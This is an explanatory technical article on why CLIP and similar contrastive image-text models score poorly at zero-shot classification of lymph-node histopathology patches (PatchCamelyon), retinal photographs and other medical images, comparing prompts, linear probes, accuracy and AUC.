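# Why contrastive image-text models fail at zero-shot classification of histopathology and other specialised medical images

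## How an image-text model classifies without labelled examples

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learns from captioned pictures. After training, the networks turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers that are more similar when the sentence fits the picture. A user can then sort new images into classes by typing a description of each class, without providing labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification.

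The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of mostly everyday things, CLIP picked the right class for 76.2% of images. That matches the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

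The method works poorly on specialised medical images. The standard example comes from histopathology, the study of disease in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. On a test of whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains cancer, the best CLIP model was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The cause could lie in the training data, the training objective, the image network, the wording of the class descriptions or the test itself. Telling these apart requires a fairly exact understanding of the method and the tissue.

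### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture's pixels into a vector (a list of numbers). OpenAI built some versions on convolutional networks (the ResNet family) and others on the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. The text encoder is also a transformer and takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each encoder ends in a learned matrix that maps its output into a space shared by images and text. CLIP then rescales each vector to length 1 to produce the embedding of the image or text.

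All embeddings have the same length, so only their direction matters. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. For each batch CLIP computes the cosine of every image with every caption, a table of about a billion numbers. Only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

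$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Here it gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction gives the probability of the correct image for caption $i$, out of all the images in the batch. If all the cosines were equal, each candidate would get a probability of 1/32,768, and the loss would be about 10.4.

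The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature. Cosines only run from −1 to 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax over 32,768 candidates. Even if the right caption had a cosine of 1 and every wrong one had −1, the right caption would get only about 0.02% of the probability. Dividing the cosines by a small $\tau$ stretches the range. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the stretch factor $1/\tau$ at 100 because training was unstable without a cap. With a factor of 100, a lead of 0.2 in cosine over every rival gives the right caption more than 99.9% of the probability.

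Before adopting this loss, OpenAI trained a network to write out each image's caption word by word. That network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing word prediction with matching images to captions made learning another four times faster. The matching method is a simplified form of ConVIRT, which Yuhao Zhang and colleagues had developed for medical images.

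The loss only requires an image's embedding to lie closer to its own caption than to the 32,767 other captions in the same batch. The model needs to learn only enough detail to do this, which is one reason it may learn little from rare kinds of image.

### From captions to classes

To classify an image, CLIP reuses the matching it learned in training:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet". This sentence is the prompt.
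2. Run each prompt through the text encoder. This gives one embedding per class, and the same embeddings serve for every image in the test.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Take the cosine between the image embedding and each prompt embedding, and divide by the temperature.
5. Apply the softmax and choose the class with the highest probability.

No weight in either network changes during these steps. The user's only influence is the choice of words.

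The prompt is a whole sentence because training captions are rarely a single word, which makes "beagle" alone an unusual input. A single word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of 80 different prompts per class, which added another 3.5 points.

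Viewing the same procedure as a linear classifier makes it easier to work out what goes wrong. A linear classifier gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $x$ is the vector for the image, $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is the bias, a single number that raises or lowers the class's score equally for all images. Normally the weights and bias both come from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot CLIP is a linear classifier with the prompt embeddings as its weights and "no bias", so the classifier is derived from text.

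With two classes, say tumour and healthy, this gets very simple. The classifier answers "tumour" whenever

$$(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{healthy}}) \cdot x > 0$$

The classification depends on one direction in the shared space, the difference between the two prompt embeddings. If that direction has little to do with how cancer changes the image embedding, the predictions will be close to random. Even with a good direction, the classifier can fail because its cut-off is fixed at zero. Suppose every tissue image is closer to the tumour prompt than to the healthy one, and the difference in cosine similarity is larger for cancerous images. That difference separates the two groups, but the classifier will label every image as a tumour. A bias term would fix this by moving the cut-off, but the prompts don't supply one.

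### Lymph nodes under the microscope

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the nearby lymph nodes first. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) gives a five-year survival rate of 99% for cancer confined to the breast and 85% once it has reached the regional nodes. To check for spread, a surgeon injects a dye or a radioactive tracer near the tumour and removes the first node it reaches, called the sentinel node. A laboratory cuts thin sections from the node and stains them with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

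A pathologist then searches the sections for metastases, cancer cells that have travelled from the original tumour. A healthy node is packed with lymphocytes, small immune cells with round, dark nuclei. Metastatic breast cancer usually appears as clusters or sheets of larger cells with larger, less regular nuclei that interrupt this pattern. For staging, a deposit wider than 2 mm is a macro-metastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 mm is a micro-metastasis, and anything smaller, even a single cell, is recorded as isolated tumour cells.

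The search is slow, and pathologists miss small deposits. In the Netherlands, if no cancer is visible in the H&E section, the laboratory has to apply another stain that marks cytokeratin, a protein found in the cancer cells but not in lymphocytes. Even then, pathologists miss some metastases.

Scanners can digitise a tissue section at around 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) per pixel, producing a whole-slide image of about 10 billion pixels. Ordinary image encoders can't accept an input that large, so researchers divide the image into small squares, called patches, and classify those.

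Litjens and colleagues assembled 1,399 whole-slide images of sentinel nodes from five Dutch medical centres for two public competitions, CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17. For the 399 slides of CAMELYON16, a lab technician and a doctoral student outlined every metastasis they found, and one of two expert breast pathologists checked the outlines. They also used neighbouring sections stained for cytokeratin to settle unclear cases and help draw the borders. The labels therefore rely partly on evidence that is not in the H&E image, and some metastases that are easy to spot with cytokeratin are hard to see without it.

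### PatchCamelyon

PatchCamelyon (PCam) is a set of 327,680 colour patches taken from CAMELYON16, each 96 by 96 pixels at 10× magnification. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* so that machine-learning researchers without pathology expertise could test models on a real diagnostic task. Each pixel covers 0.972 microns, so a patch is about 93 microns wide, and a 2 mm metastasis would span about 21 patches.

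Bas Veeling's *PatchCamelyon (PCam)* page, which hosts the dataset, describes a test set of 32,768 patches, half positive and half negative, with no slide shared between the training and test sets. (The PCam paper describes a 12.5% test share, which would be 40,960 patches, but the released files have 32,768 and CLIP's evaluation uses that number.) The test set follows CAMELYON16's own split, so its patches come from about 130 slides and two hospitals, a much narrower sample than the patch count suggests. The sampling also used a small neural network to reject some candidate patches and keep harder negatives, so PCam is probably harder than a random sample of lymph-node tissue.

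A patch is labelled positive if its central 32 by 32 pixel square contains at least one pixel of tumour. Tumour elsewhere in the patch does not affect the label. The square is about 31 microns across and covers one ninth of the patch. The border around it is there to suit networks that later run over entire slides.

Under this rule, a single tumour pixel at the edge of the central square makes a patch positive even if the rest is normal, while a patch that is mostly tumour can be labelled "healthy" if its central square contains none. A classifier fitted on labelled patches can learn this convention, at least in part, but a prompt that describes the whole patch can't account for it. For some patches, the prompt that matches the label describes the picture falsely. Veeling and colleagues don't report how many such patches there are, so it is hard to say how many points a zero-shot model loses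 because of the rule.

### CLIP's prompts for lymph nodes

Radford and colleagues show one randomly drawn zero-shot CLIP prediction from each of 36 tests. For PCam, the two prompts are "this is a photo of lymph node tumor tissue" and "this is a photo of healthy lymph node tissue". The patch they drew is healthy, but CLIP gave the healthy prompt a probability of 22.81%, leaving 77.19% for the tumour prompt.

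The temperature makes this mistake look fairly confident. The models released in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository multiply the cosines by 100 before the softmax, so odds of 77 to 23 correspond to a difference of about 0.012 between the two cosines. A difference of 0.05 would have produced more than 99%. The image embedding was therefore almost equally close to both prompts, and one random patch isn't enough to tell whether that small difference is typical.

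There is also some doubt about which words produced CLIP's published PCam score. OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* lists the prompts that, according to its introduction, produced the scores in the paper. For PCam they are "this is a photo of lymph node" and "this is a photo of lymph node containing metastatic tumor tissue", which differ from the wording in the illustration. The pair is also odd, because the first prompt is true of every patch in the dataset, cancerous or not.

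### Probes and scores

A zero-shot classifier can do badly because the image embedding lacks the necessary information or because the prompts fail to pick it out. To tell which, researchers usually use a linear probe. They freeze the image encoder, run labelled training images through it, and fit a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. For PCam, Radford and colleagues fitted theirs on 294,912 labelled patches, the training and validation sets together. Since zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier, they treat the probe's score as a rough upper bound on what any prompts could achieve.

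Bad wording is only one possible cause of a gap between the probe's score and the score from prompts. For the Vision Transformer models, the probe uses the encoder's output before the final matrix that maps it into the shared space, while the text-derived classifier uses the output after that mapping, which can lose information. The probe also has a bias term, because the software adds one by default, and the text-derived classifier has none.

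A few-shot classifier is a probe fitted with only a few labelled examples per class, typically 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP did as well as a probe fitted on the same encoder with four examples per class. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the prompt naming the concept directly, whereas a single example image contains many things, any of which could be the concept. This advantage presumably shrinks when the text encoder represents the name poorly. Radford and colleagues also doubted that zero-shot scores are a meaningful measure on tasks like classifying lymph-node tumours, which almost no human could do without first seeing examples.

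Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% on a balanced two-class test like PCam. On 32,768 images, random guessing will nearly always score within one percentage point of 50%. A model that scores 53% is therefore not just guessing, though it would be useless in practice.

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, which a text-derived classifier can't adjust, as the two-class formula above shows. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For a pair of prompts, the score is the image's cosine with the tumour prompt minus its cosine with the healthy prompt. An AUC of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative one, 0.5 means the ranking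 is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the ranking is informative but reversed.

A model that labels every PCam patch as tumour has an accuracy of exactly 50%, but its AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Zero-shot accuracy near chance therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's embeddings lack the information needed to separate the classes. When a paper also reports AUC, that is the better guide to how well the embeddings separate them.

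For comparison, the best network that Veeling and colleagues trained on labelled PCam patches, a small one with 119,000 weights, reached 89.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.963. On the 129 whole slides of the CAMELYON16 test, *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports an AUC of 0.994 for the best algorithm, 0.966 for pathologists without a time limit and 0.810 for pathologists with one.

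## How web-trained models score on tissue and other medical images

### CLIP's nine PCam scores

The CLIP version that did best overall scored 63.0% on PCam. Radford and colleagues also published scores for eight other versions. Five of the nine use a ResNet as the image encoder, and x4, x16 and x64 in their names mean roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the computation of a ResNet-50. The other four use a Vision Transformer (ViT), in a base (B) or large (L) size. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the squares the network cuts the image into.

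| Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | PCam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 55.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 65.8 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50x64 | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 58.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6 | 48.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 76.2 | 63.0 |

For comparison, Radford and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a linear probe on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels rather than captions. The probe reached 82.5% on PCam, 19.5 points ahead of zero-shot CLIP. Across all 27 tests, zero-shot CLIP beat the probe on 16, including ImageNet, where it led by 1.9 points. Its deficit was larger than on PCam in only two tests: sorting satellite images (EuroSAT, 37.1 points) and judging the distance to the nearest car (KITTI, 34.0 points).

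Larger models improve PCam scores, but unevenly. The biggest ResNet uses 44 times the computation of the smallest and scores 7.4 points higher on PCam, but the next two models up from the smallest score slightly lower than it does. The Vision Transformers are less consistent. ViT-B/16 is the same size as ViT-B/32 but divides images into smaller squares, and it scores 5.4 points higher on ImageNet and 10.3 points lower on PCam. ViT-L/14 is much larger than ViT-B/32 and scores 12.1 points higher on ImageNet, but the two score almost the same on PCam.

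The 336-pixel version is ViT-L/14 with some extra training on larger images. It scores 4.2 points higher on PCam than the original. This is odd because PCam patches are only 96 pixels wide, so both versions enlarge them, and enlarging them further adds no detail. Some of the difference in scores between models may therefore have little to do with how well they classify tissue.

Across the nine models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and PCam accuracy is about 0.45, which could easily be luck with so few models. Radford and colleagues found that the average error over all their tests falls smoothly as computation grows, while scores on individual tests are "much noisier", as they are on PCam.

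### What "near chance" means here

A score can be near chance in the sense that luck could explain it, or in the sense that it is of little use. For CLIP on PCam only the second is true. If a model guessed at random on all 32,768 test patches, the standard error of its accuracy (roughly, how far from 50% the score would typically land) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32{,}768}} \approx 0.0028,$$

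or 0.28 percentage points. The best overall model is 13 points above chance, which is 47 standard errors.

CLIP's accuracy of 63.0% reflects weak information about the correct labels. A reader who knows the answer for a share $k$ of the patches and flips a coin for the rest has an accuracy of $k + (1-k)/2$, so an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to $k = 2a - 1$. CLIP's accuracy is therefore equivalent to knowing the answer for 26% of the patches, and the ResNet-50 probe's 82.5% is equivalent to knowing it for 65%. CLIP gets about 12,100 patches wrong and the probe about 5,700.

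Radford and colleagues estimated that a linear probe on CLIP's own image features would need about 15 labelled patches per class to match zero-shot CLIP on PCam, compared with a median of 5.4 examples per class across the datasets they tested. The prompts are therefore of some use, but a pathologist could label the 30 patches needed for PCam's two classes in a few minutes.

ViT-B/16's accuracy of 48.1% is about seven standard errors below chance. On these patches, the direction from the healthy prompt to the tumour prompt points very slightly the wrong way. Swapping the two answers would raise accuracy only to 51.9%, so it would not produce a useful classifier.

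That calculation treats the patches as independent, but they aren't, because patches from the same slide share their staining and scanner. The test set has roughly 250 patches per slide. If the errors on two patches from one slide had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the score would grow by a factor of about $1 + 251 \times 0.05 \approx 13.6$, and the standard error would rise to about 1 point. The 63.0% would still be far above chance, but the 48.1% would be only about two standard errors below it, so the same model might score above or below 50% on slides from other hospitals.

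Radford and colleagues report no AUC for PCam, so we can't tell from their paper whether ViT-B/16 ranks the patches badly or only has its cut-off in the wrong place.

### Other kinds of tissue

PCam is a single test on one organ, and CLIP's results on other tissue are less uniformly poor. In *PathGen-1.6M*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP on nine tissue image datasets, as baselines for their own pathology-trained model. *Patho-R1* (2025), a paper on a pathology model that reasons in text, reports scores for a base and a large CLIP on four of the same datasets.

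| Test (tissue) | Sun and colleagues: CLIP (%) | Sun and colleagues: CLIP-L (%) | *Patho-R1*: CLIP-B (%) | *Patho-R1*: CLIP-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Lung (lung) | 33.1 | 70.4 | 54.7 | 70.3 |
| LC-Colon (colon) | 75.7 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| CRC100K (colon and rectum) | 26.2 | 40.3 | – | – |
| SkinCancer (skin) | 9.6 | 19.4 | – | – |
| PCam (lymph node) | 53.9 | 55.5 | – | – |
| BACH (breast) | 21.7 | 34.3 | – | – |
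| Osteo (bone) | 46.9 | 53.9 | – | – |
| WSSSLUAD (lung) | 64.6 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| SICAPv2 (prostate) | 32.8 | 25.4 | 25.7 | 15.4 |

These percentages aren't comparable from row to row, because the tests have different numbers of classes. CRC100K has nine tissue types, so 40.3% is well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing, but still too low to be useful. LC-Colon has only two classes, so 81.1% is a modest success. LC-Lung has three equally common classes, so the smaller model's 33.1% is about what it would get by giving every image the same label.

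On WSSSLUAD, two biomedical models that do poorly elsewhere in Sun and colleagues' comparison score 65.4% and 65.2%, very close to the smaller CLIP's 64.6%. One possible reason is that about 65% of the images belong to one class and the models mostly name that class. If so, the 64.6% is almost no evidence that the smaller CLIP can tell the classes apart, and the larger model's 81.2% is less impressive than it looks.

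In Sun and colleagues' results, the larger CLIP model scores higher than the smaller one on eight of the nine tests and averages 51.3% against 40.6%. On the four tests that the two papers share, the larger model leads by an average of 13 points in Sun and colleagues' results but by less than 1 point in *Patho-R1*. On WSSSLUAD, the order of the two models is reversed between the papers.

The two papers used nearly the same prompt, "a H&E image of" or "an H&E image of" followed by the class name, though *Patho-R1* also added synonyms, such as "adenocarcinoma of the colon" for "colon adenocarcinoma". The evaluations look almost identical as described, but the smaller model's score on LC-Lung differed by more than 20 points between them. The smaller models may have been different versions of CLIP, or the papers may have used different subsets of the images. A difference of a few points between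 two web-trained models on a single tissue test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

On PCam, Sun and colleagues got 53.9% and 55.5%, within the 48.1% to 65.0% that Radford and colleagues reported for CLIP models, but Sun and colleagues' larger model scored lower than expected. If it is ViT-L/14, Radford and colleagues got 58.8% from it, and 63.0% from the 336-pixel version. OpenAI's weights are public and fixed, so the most likely cause is the wording of the prompts. OpenAI's prompts describe the picture as a photo of a lymph node, while Sun and colleagues' template describes it as an H&E image. Differences in how the two teams resized the patches could also matter. These numbers are best read as a range of 48% to 65% for a CLIP model with reasonable prompts.

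### Does scale close the gap?

CLIP dates from 2021, and its successors were trained on far more data. *LR0.FM* (2025), a benchmark on low-resolution images, lists their training sets. OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, was trained on 1 to 5 billion image-text pairs, and Meta's MetaCLIP on up to 2.5 billion. Google's SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax by classifying each pair separately as matching or not, was trained on 10 billion, 25 times as many as CLIP.

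The extra data has helped little with tissue. In *MIEB*, Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested 50 image and image-text models on 130 tasks, including zero-shot PCam. Eight SigLIP models scored between 50.6% and 69.2% on PCam. The best was about 4 points above the best CLIP model but 13 points below the probe on an ordinary ResNet-50. The largest SigLIP model scored 54.8%, lower than the smallest CLIP model in Radford and colleagues' results.

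That model averages 70.8% over the 23 zero-shot tasks in MIEB, a score that no other model in the benchmark's overall top 20 exceeds, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 averages 62.1%. So training on more pairs with a better recipe clearly improved the average score but produced no reliable improvement on lymph nodes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that scaling improves classification in general but "not universally".

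The unevenness may come partly from which of the model's two encoders is enlarged. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) paired five image encoders with six text encoders and trained all 30 combinations on 3 million captioned pictures and again on 12 million. For most image encoders, the average score over 30 zero-shot tasks rose as the text encoder grew, peaked and then fell. Linear-probe scores for the same image encoders did not fall in this way.

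The larger text encoders overfitted. They matched the training captions better but transferred worse. Stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) on the text encoder alone removed the problem. The drop in transfer was steepest on fine-grained tasks, where the classes look alike. Telling a patch with a few cancer cells from one with none is arguably such a task, although the result is an average and not a PCam score.

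This result calls for some caution because Char and colleagues' training sets were over 30 times smaller than CLIP's, and overfitting tends to shrink as data grows. Their largest image encoder, when trained on 12 million pairs, also did best with the largest text encoder. Still, the study shows that the sizes of the image and text encoders need to be considered separately, and that a larger pair can be worse at zero-shot classification even when its image features are no worse.

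A newer web-trained model, such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 or Meta's Perception Encoder, might still score better on PCam, but expecting one to break the pattern requires a reason other than a high ImageNet score. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports 78.2% on ImageNet for its base-size model with 16-pixel squares, about 10 points above the CLIP model of the same shape and above every CLIP model in the first table, but its results on photographs of the retina are barely better than guessing.

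### Retinal photographs

Those results come from *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on colour photographs of the back of the eye. Eye clinics take these photographs to screen for diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, two common causes of blindness. Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina, which shows up as tiny bleeds and leaks. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its main sign in a photograph is a pale hollow in the centre of the nerve head (the cup) that has grown large relative to the whole head (the disc).

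FOCUS covers ten public datasets from Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and Spain. Restrepo and colleagues converted the datasets' labels into three yes-or-no tasks: detecting any diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy severe enough to refer to a specialist, and glaucoma-type damage to the optic nerve. Some datasets lack labels for some tasks, so there are 19 combinations of dataset and task. The main measure is the AUC.

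The benchmark includes six contrastive image-text models. The small CLIP ViT-B/32 and a base-size SigLIP 2 are web-trained. MedSigLIP was trained on many kinds of medical images, and EyeCLIP, RET-CLIP and FLAIR were trained on images of the eye. Every model got the same prompts, which for diabetic retinopathy were "A fundus photograph of a retina with diabetic retinopathy" (the fundus is the back of the eye) and a matching sentence about a healthy retina.

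Restrepo and colleagues repeated the test with three other wordings. One used only the name of the condition, with "No" in front of it for the healthy class. Another contrasted "A retina with" and "A retina without" the condition. The third described an image showing signs, or no signs, of the condition. The table gives the AUC for each wording, averaged over the 19 combinations.

| Model | Training images | Main wording | Name only | With/without | Signs of |
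|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | web | 0.515 | 0.563 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
| SigLIP 2 | web | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.548 |
| MedSigLIP | medical | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.406 |
| EyeCLIP | eye | 0.511 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.504 |
| RET-CLIP | eye | 0.689 | 0.618 | 0.604 | 0.572 |
| FLAIR | eye | 0.720 | 0.696 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

The two web-trained models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, score at most 0.57 with any prompt wording, close to the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. Better wording raises CLIP's score by about 5 points but does not improve SigLIP 2's, and which model scores higher depends on the wording.

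The average near 0.5 hides some variation between datasets, because scores above and below chance partly cancel out. SigLIP 2's AUC ranges from 0.43 on REFUGE, a Chinese glaucoma dataset, to 0.63 on two of the retinopathy datasets, and even 0.63 is poor. A linear probe on the same image encoders does much better on nearly every dataset, so the encoders do capture information that helps classify the photographs.

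MedSigLIP's results are the strangest. With the with/without wording, its AUC is 0.373, so reversing its answers would give 0.627, better than any of its four actual results. The prompts do pick out something related to disease, but the direction of that relationship changes with the wording. A user with only unlabelled photographs couldn't detect the reversal.

Training on eye images doesn't guarantee a good result either. EyeCLIP does no better than CLIP. FLAIR is the best model under every wording, but it does best on diabetic retinopathy. With the main wording, it scores 0.93 on IDRiD, an Indian retinopathy dataset, but only 0.53, 0.47 and 0.40 on the three datasets with only glaucoma labels. Restrepo and colleagues point out that glaucoma labels follow different rules in different datasets, which makes the task harder. All the model families they tested scored lower on glaucoma.

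FOCUS provides little evidence about scale in contrastive models, since both web-trained ones are small. It also compares multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, averaged 0.648 when asked yes-or-no questions about the photographs. MedGemma, a medically trained version of the same size, averaged 0.777. A MedGemma with only 4 billion weights did no worse, so the larger size didn't help.

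### One-sided predictions

A two-class model can also fail by giving nearly every image the same label. Plain accuracy hides this when one class is more common, as is usual in medicine.

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, tested CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captioned figures from biomedical papers, on close-up photographs of skin. The models had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevus, an ordinary mole. Both "frequently predict the benign class", so they missed many of the melanomas. One of the test sets has 101 melanomas among its 320 images, so a model that labelled every image "nevus" would be right on 68.4% of them and miss every cancer. Patrício and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of moles correctly identified,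 on which such a model scores 50%.

Their finding doesn't transfer directly to zero-shot classification as CLIP's developers meant it, because their method has two steps. First, the image-text model scores a photograph against a list of visual signs that dermatologists use, and a threshold turns each score into present or absent. Then a language model names the diagnosis based on these signs. If few signs pass the threshold, the language model may reasonably output "mole", so the bias towards the benign class could come from the threshold or the language model as well as from CLIP. When Patrício and colleagues skipped the list and compared each photograph directly with a sentence naming the diagnosis, results were generally worse than those of their best two-step method.

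FOCUS has a clearer example, because it reports both accuracy and AUC. On glaucoma, the three eye-trained models averaged 75.7% accuracy with an AUC of 0.541. They could barely tell diseased eyes from healthy ones, and presumably scored well because most of the eyes were healthy and the models labelled most of them healthy. On retinopathy that needs a referral, the same models averaged 44.0% accuracy with an AUC of 0.672. They ranked these eyes moderately well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Accuracy alone would make the models look better at glaucoma than at retinopathy, although the AUCs show the reverse.

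The models' probabilities are also unreliable. Restrepo and colleagues grouped predictions by the probability of disease the model gave, then compared each group's average probability with the share of eyes that had the disease. Across CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MedSigLIP, the two differed by an average of 27.5 percentage points.

Some CLIP-based detectors mostly raise false alarms and others mostly miss disease, so knowing that a detector is built on CLIP does not tell a user which error to expect. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection with CLIP in Medical Imaging*, Marzullo and Ranzini applied four such detectors, designed to find defects in manufactured goods, to brain scans of patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. The detectors had to outline the tumours, which is harder than saying whether there is one. Without training on medical images, all four did very badly, with an overlap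 between predicted and true outlines of 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. AnoVL marked 98% of the tumour tissue but also 37% of everything else, so only about 2% of what it marked was tumour. Two others, AdaCLIP and AnomalyCLIP, missed 84% of the tumour tissue.

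## Whether the image features or the text prompts are at fault

CLIP's best overall model scores 63.0% on PCam. Its errors may come from image embeddings that hardly differ between cancerous and healthy patches, or from prompts that miss the difference. Better wording or some labelled examples could make up for bad prompts, but bad image features call for a different encoder. On PCam, most of the lost accuracy is due to the prompts, though the image features also fall short.

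### How a probe limits what prompts can do

Radford and colleagues treat the accuracy of a linear probe fitted on plenty of labels as a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy. The probe classifies an image with embedding $x$ as tumour when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. Any pair of prompts gives a classifier of the same form, with $w$ equal to the difference between the prompt embeddings and $b$ equal to zero. The best possible probe is therefore at least as accurate as the best pair of prompts, including pairs nobody has tried.

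If a well-fitted linear probe on the image features scores 60%, no prompt wording will do much better. A score of 85% doesn't prove that better prompts would help. It shows that some linear rule separates the classes fairly well, but there may be no English sentences whose embeddings produce that rule.

For the Vision Transformers, the probe works on the features from before the final matrix. Write $f$ for those features and $P$ for the matrix. The embedding $x$ is $Pf$ rescaled to length 1, and rescaling doesn't change the sign of a score, so the prompts' rule becomes

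$$(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{healthy}}) \cdot Pf = P^{\top}(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{healthy}}) \cdot f > 0$$

This is still a linear rule on $f$, so the bound still holds, but it is looser than it would be in the shared space. In ViT-L/14, $f$ has 1,024 dimensions and the shared space has 768, so a probe can use at least 256 independent directions that a prompt can't. If part of the cancer signal lies in those directions, the probe will find it and people will blame the prompts for missing it.

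The probe also benefits from its bias term and because it can learn that PCam's labels depend only on the central square of each image. The performance gap between the probe and the prompts is therefore an upper limit on the loss due to the prompts, and the actual loss is probably somewhat smaller.

### An error budget for PCam

The probe on the CLIP model that scores 63.0% zero-shot reaches 85.6%. *Quilt-1M* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a dataset of a million captioned pathology images, lists a supervised result of 97.5% on PCam. Taken at face value, these three figures split CLIP's 37.0 points of error into 22.6 points that the probe recovers, 11.9 points between the probe and the supervised result, and 2.5 points that remain under supervision.

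| Part of the error | Points | Test patches |
|---|---|---|
| Goes away when a probe replaces the prompts | 22.6 | 7,400 |
| Goes away when the supervised system replaces the probe | 11.9 | 3,900 |
| Remains | 2.5 | 800 |

On this count, up to 61% of the errors come from the prompts.

However, the 97.5% is probably an AUC, not an accuracy. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute it only to the state-of-the-art model for the dataset. The likely source is *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020), which reports an AUC of 0.975 on PCam, the best in its comparison. A model with an AUC of 0.975 usually has a noticeably lower accuracy. The best network of Veeling and colleagues had an AUC of 0.963 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

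With 89.8% as the reference, the middle part of the budget shrinks from 11.9 points to 4.2 and the remainder grows to 10.2. The 22.6-point part doesn't change, because it is computed from two accuracies of the same image encoder on the same patches.

The middle part is hard to interpret because the supervised system is a different network that learned all its features from lymph-node patches. This part reflects both the weakness of CLIP's features, which may be related to magnification and patch size, and the limits of a linear classifier.

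The nine CLIP versions together are stronger evidence against the prompts than the single best model is. Their probes, which use labels instead of prompts, all score between 82.7% and 85.8%, while their zero-shot scores range from 48.1% to 65.0%. ViT-B/16 has the worst zero-shot score, but its probe, at 83.5%, beats those of the three smallest ResNets.

A probe score in the mid-80s is unremarkable for CLIP, though. Radford and colleagues fitted probes to 66 image networks, and all of them scored between 80.4% and 87.0% on PCam. MoCo v2, which learned from ordinary photographs without labels or captions, scored 85.6%, the same as CLIP's best overall model. Nearly any network trained on photographs seems to learn enough about texture and colour to classify most of these patches correctly, given many labels that show which textures matter. So CLIP's image features do contain useful information,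 but I see little here to suggest that CLIP learned anything about cancer specifically.

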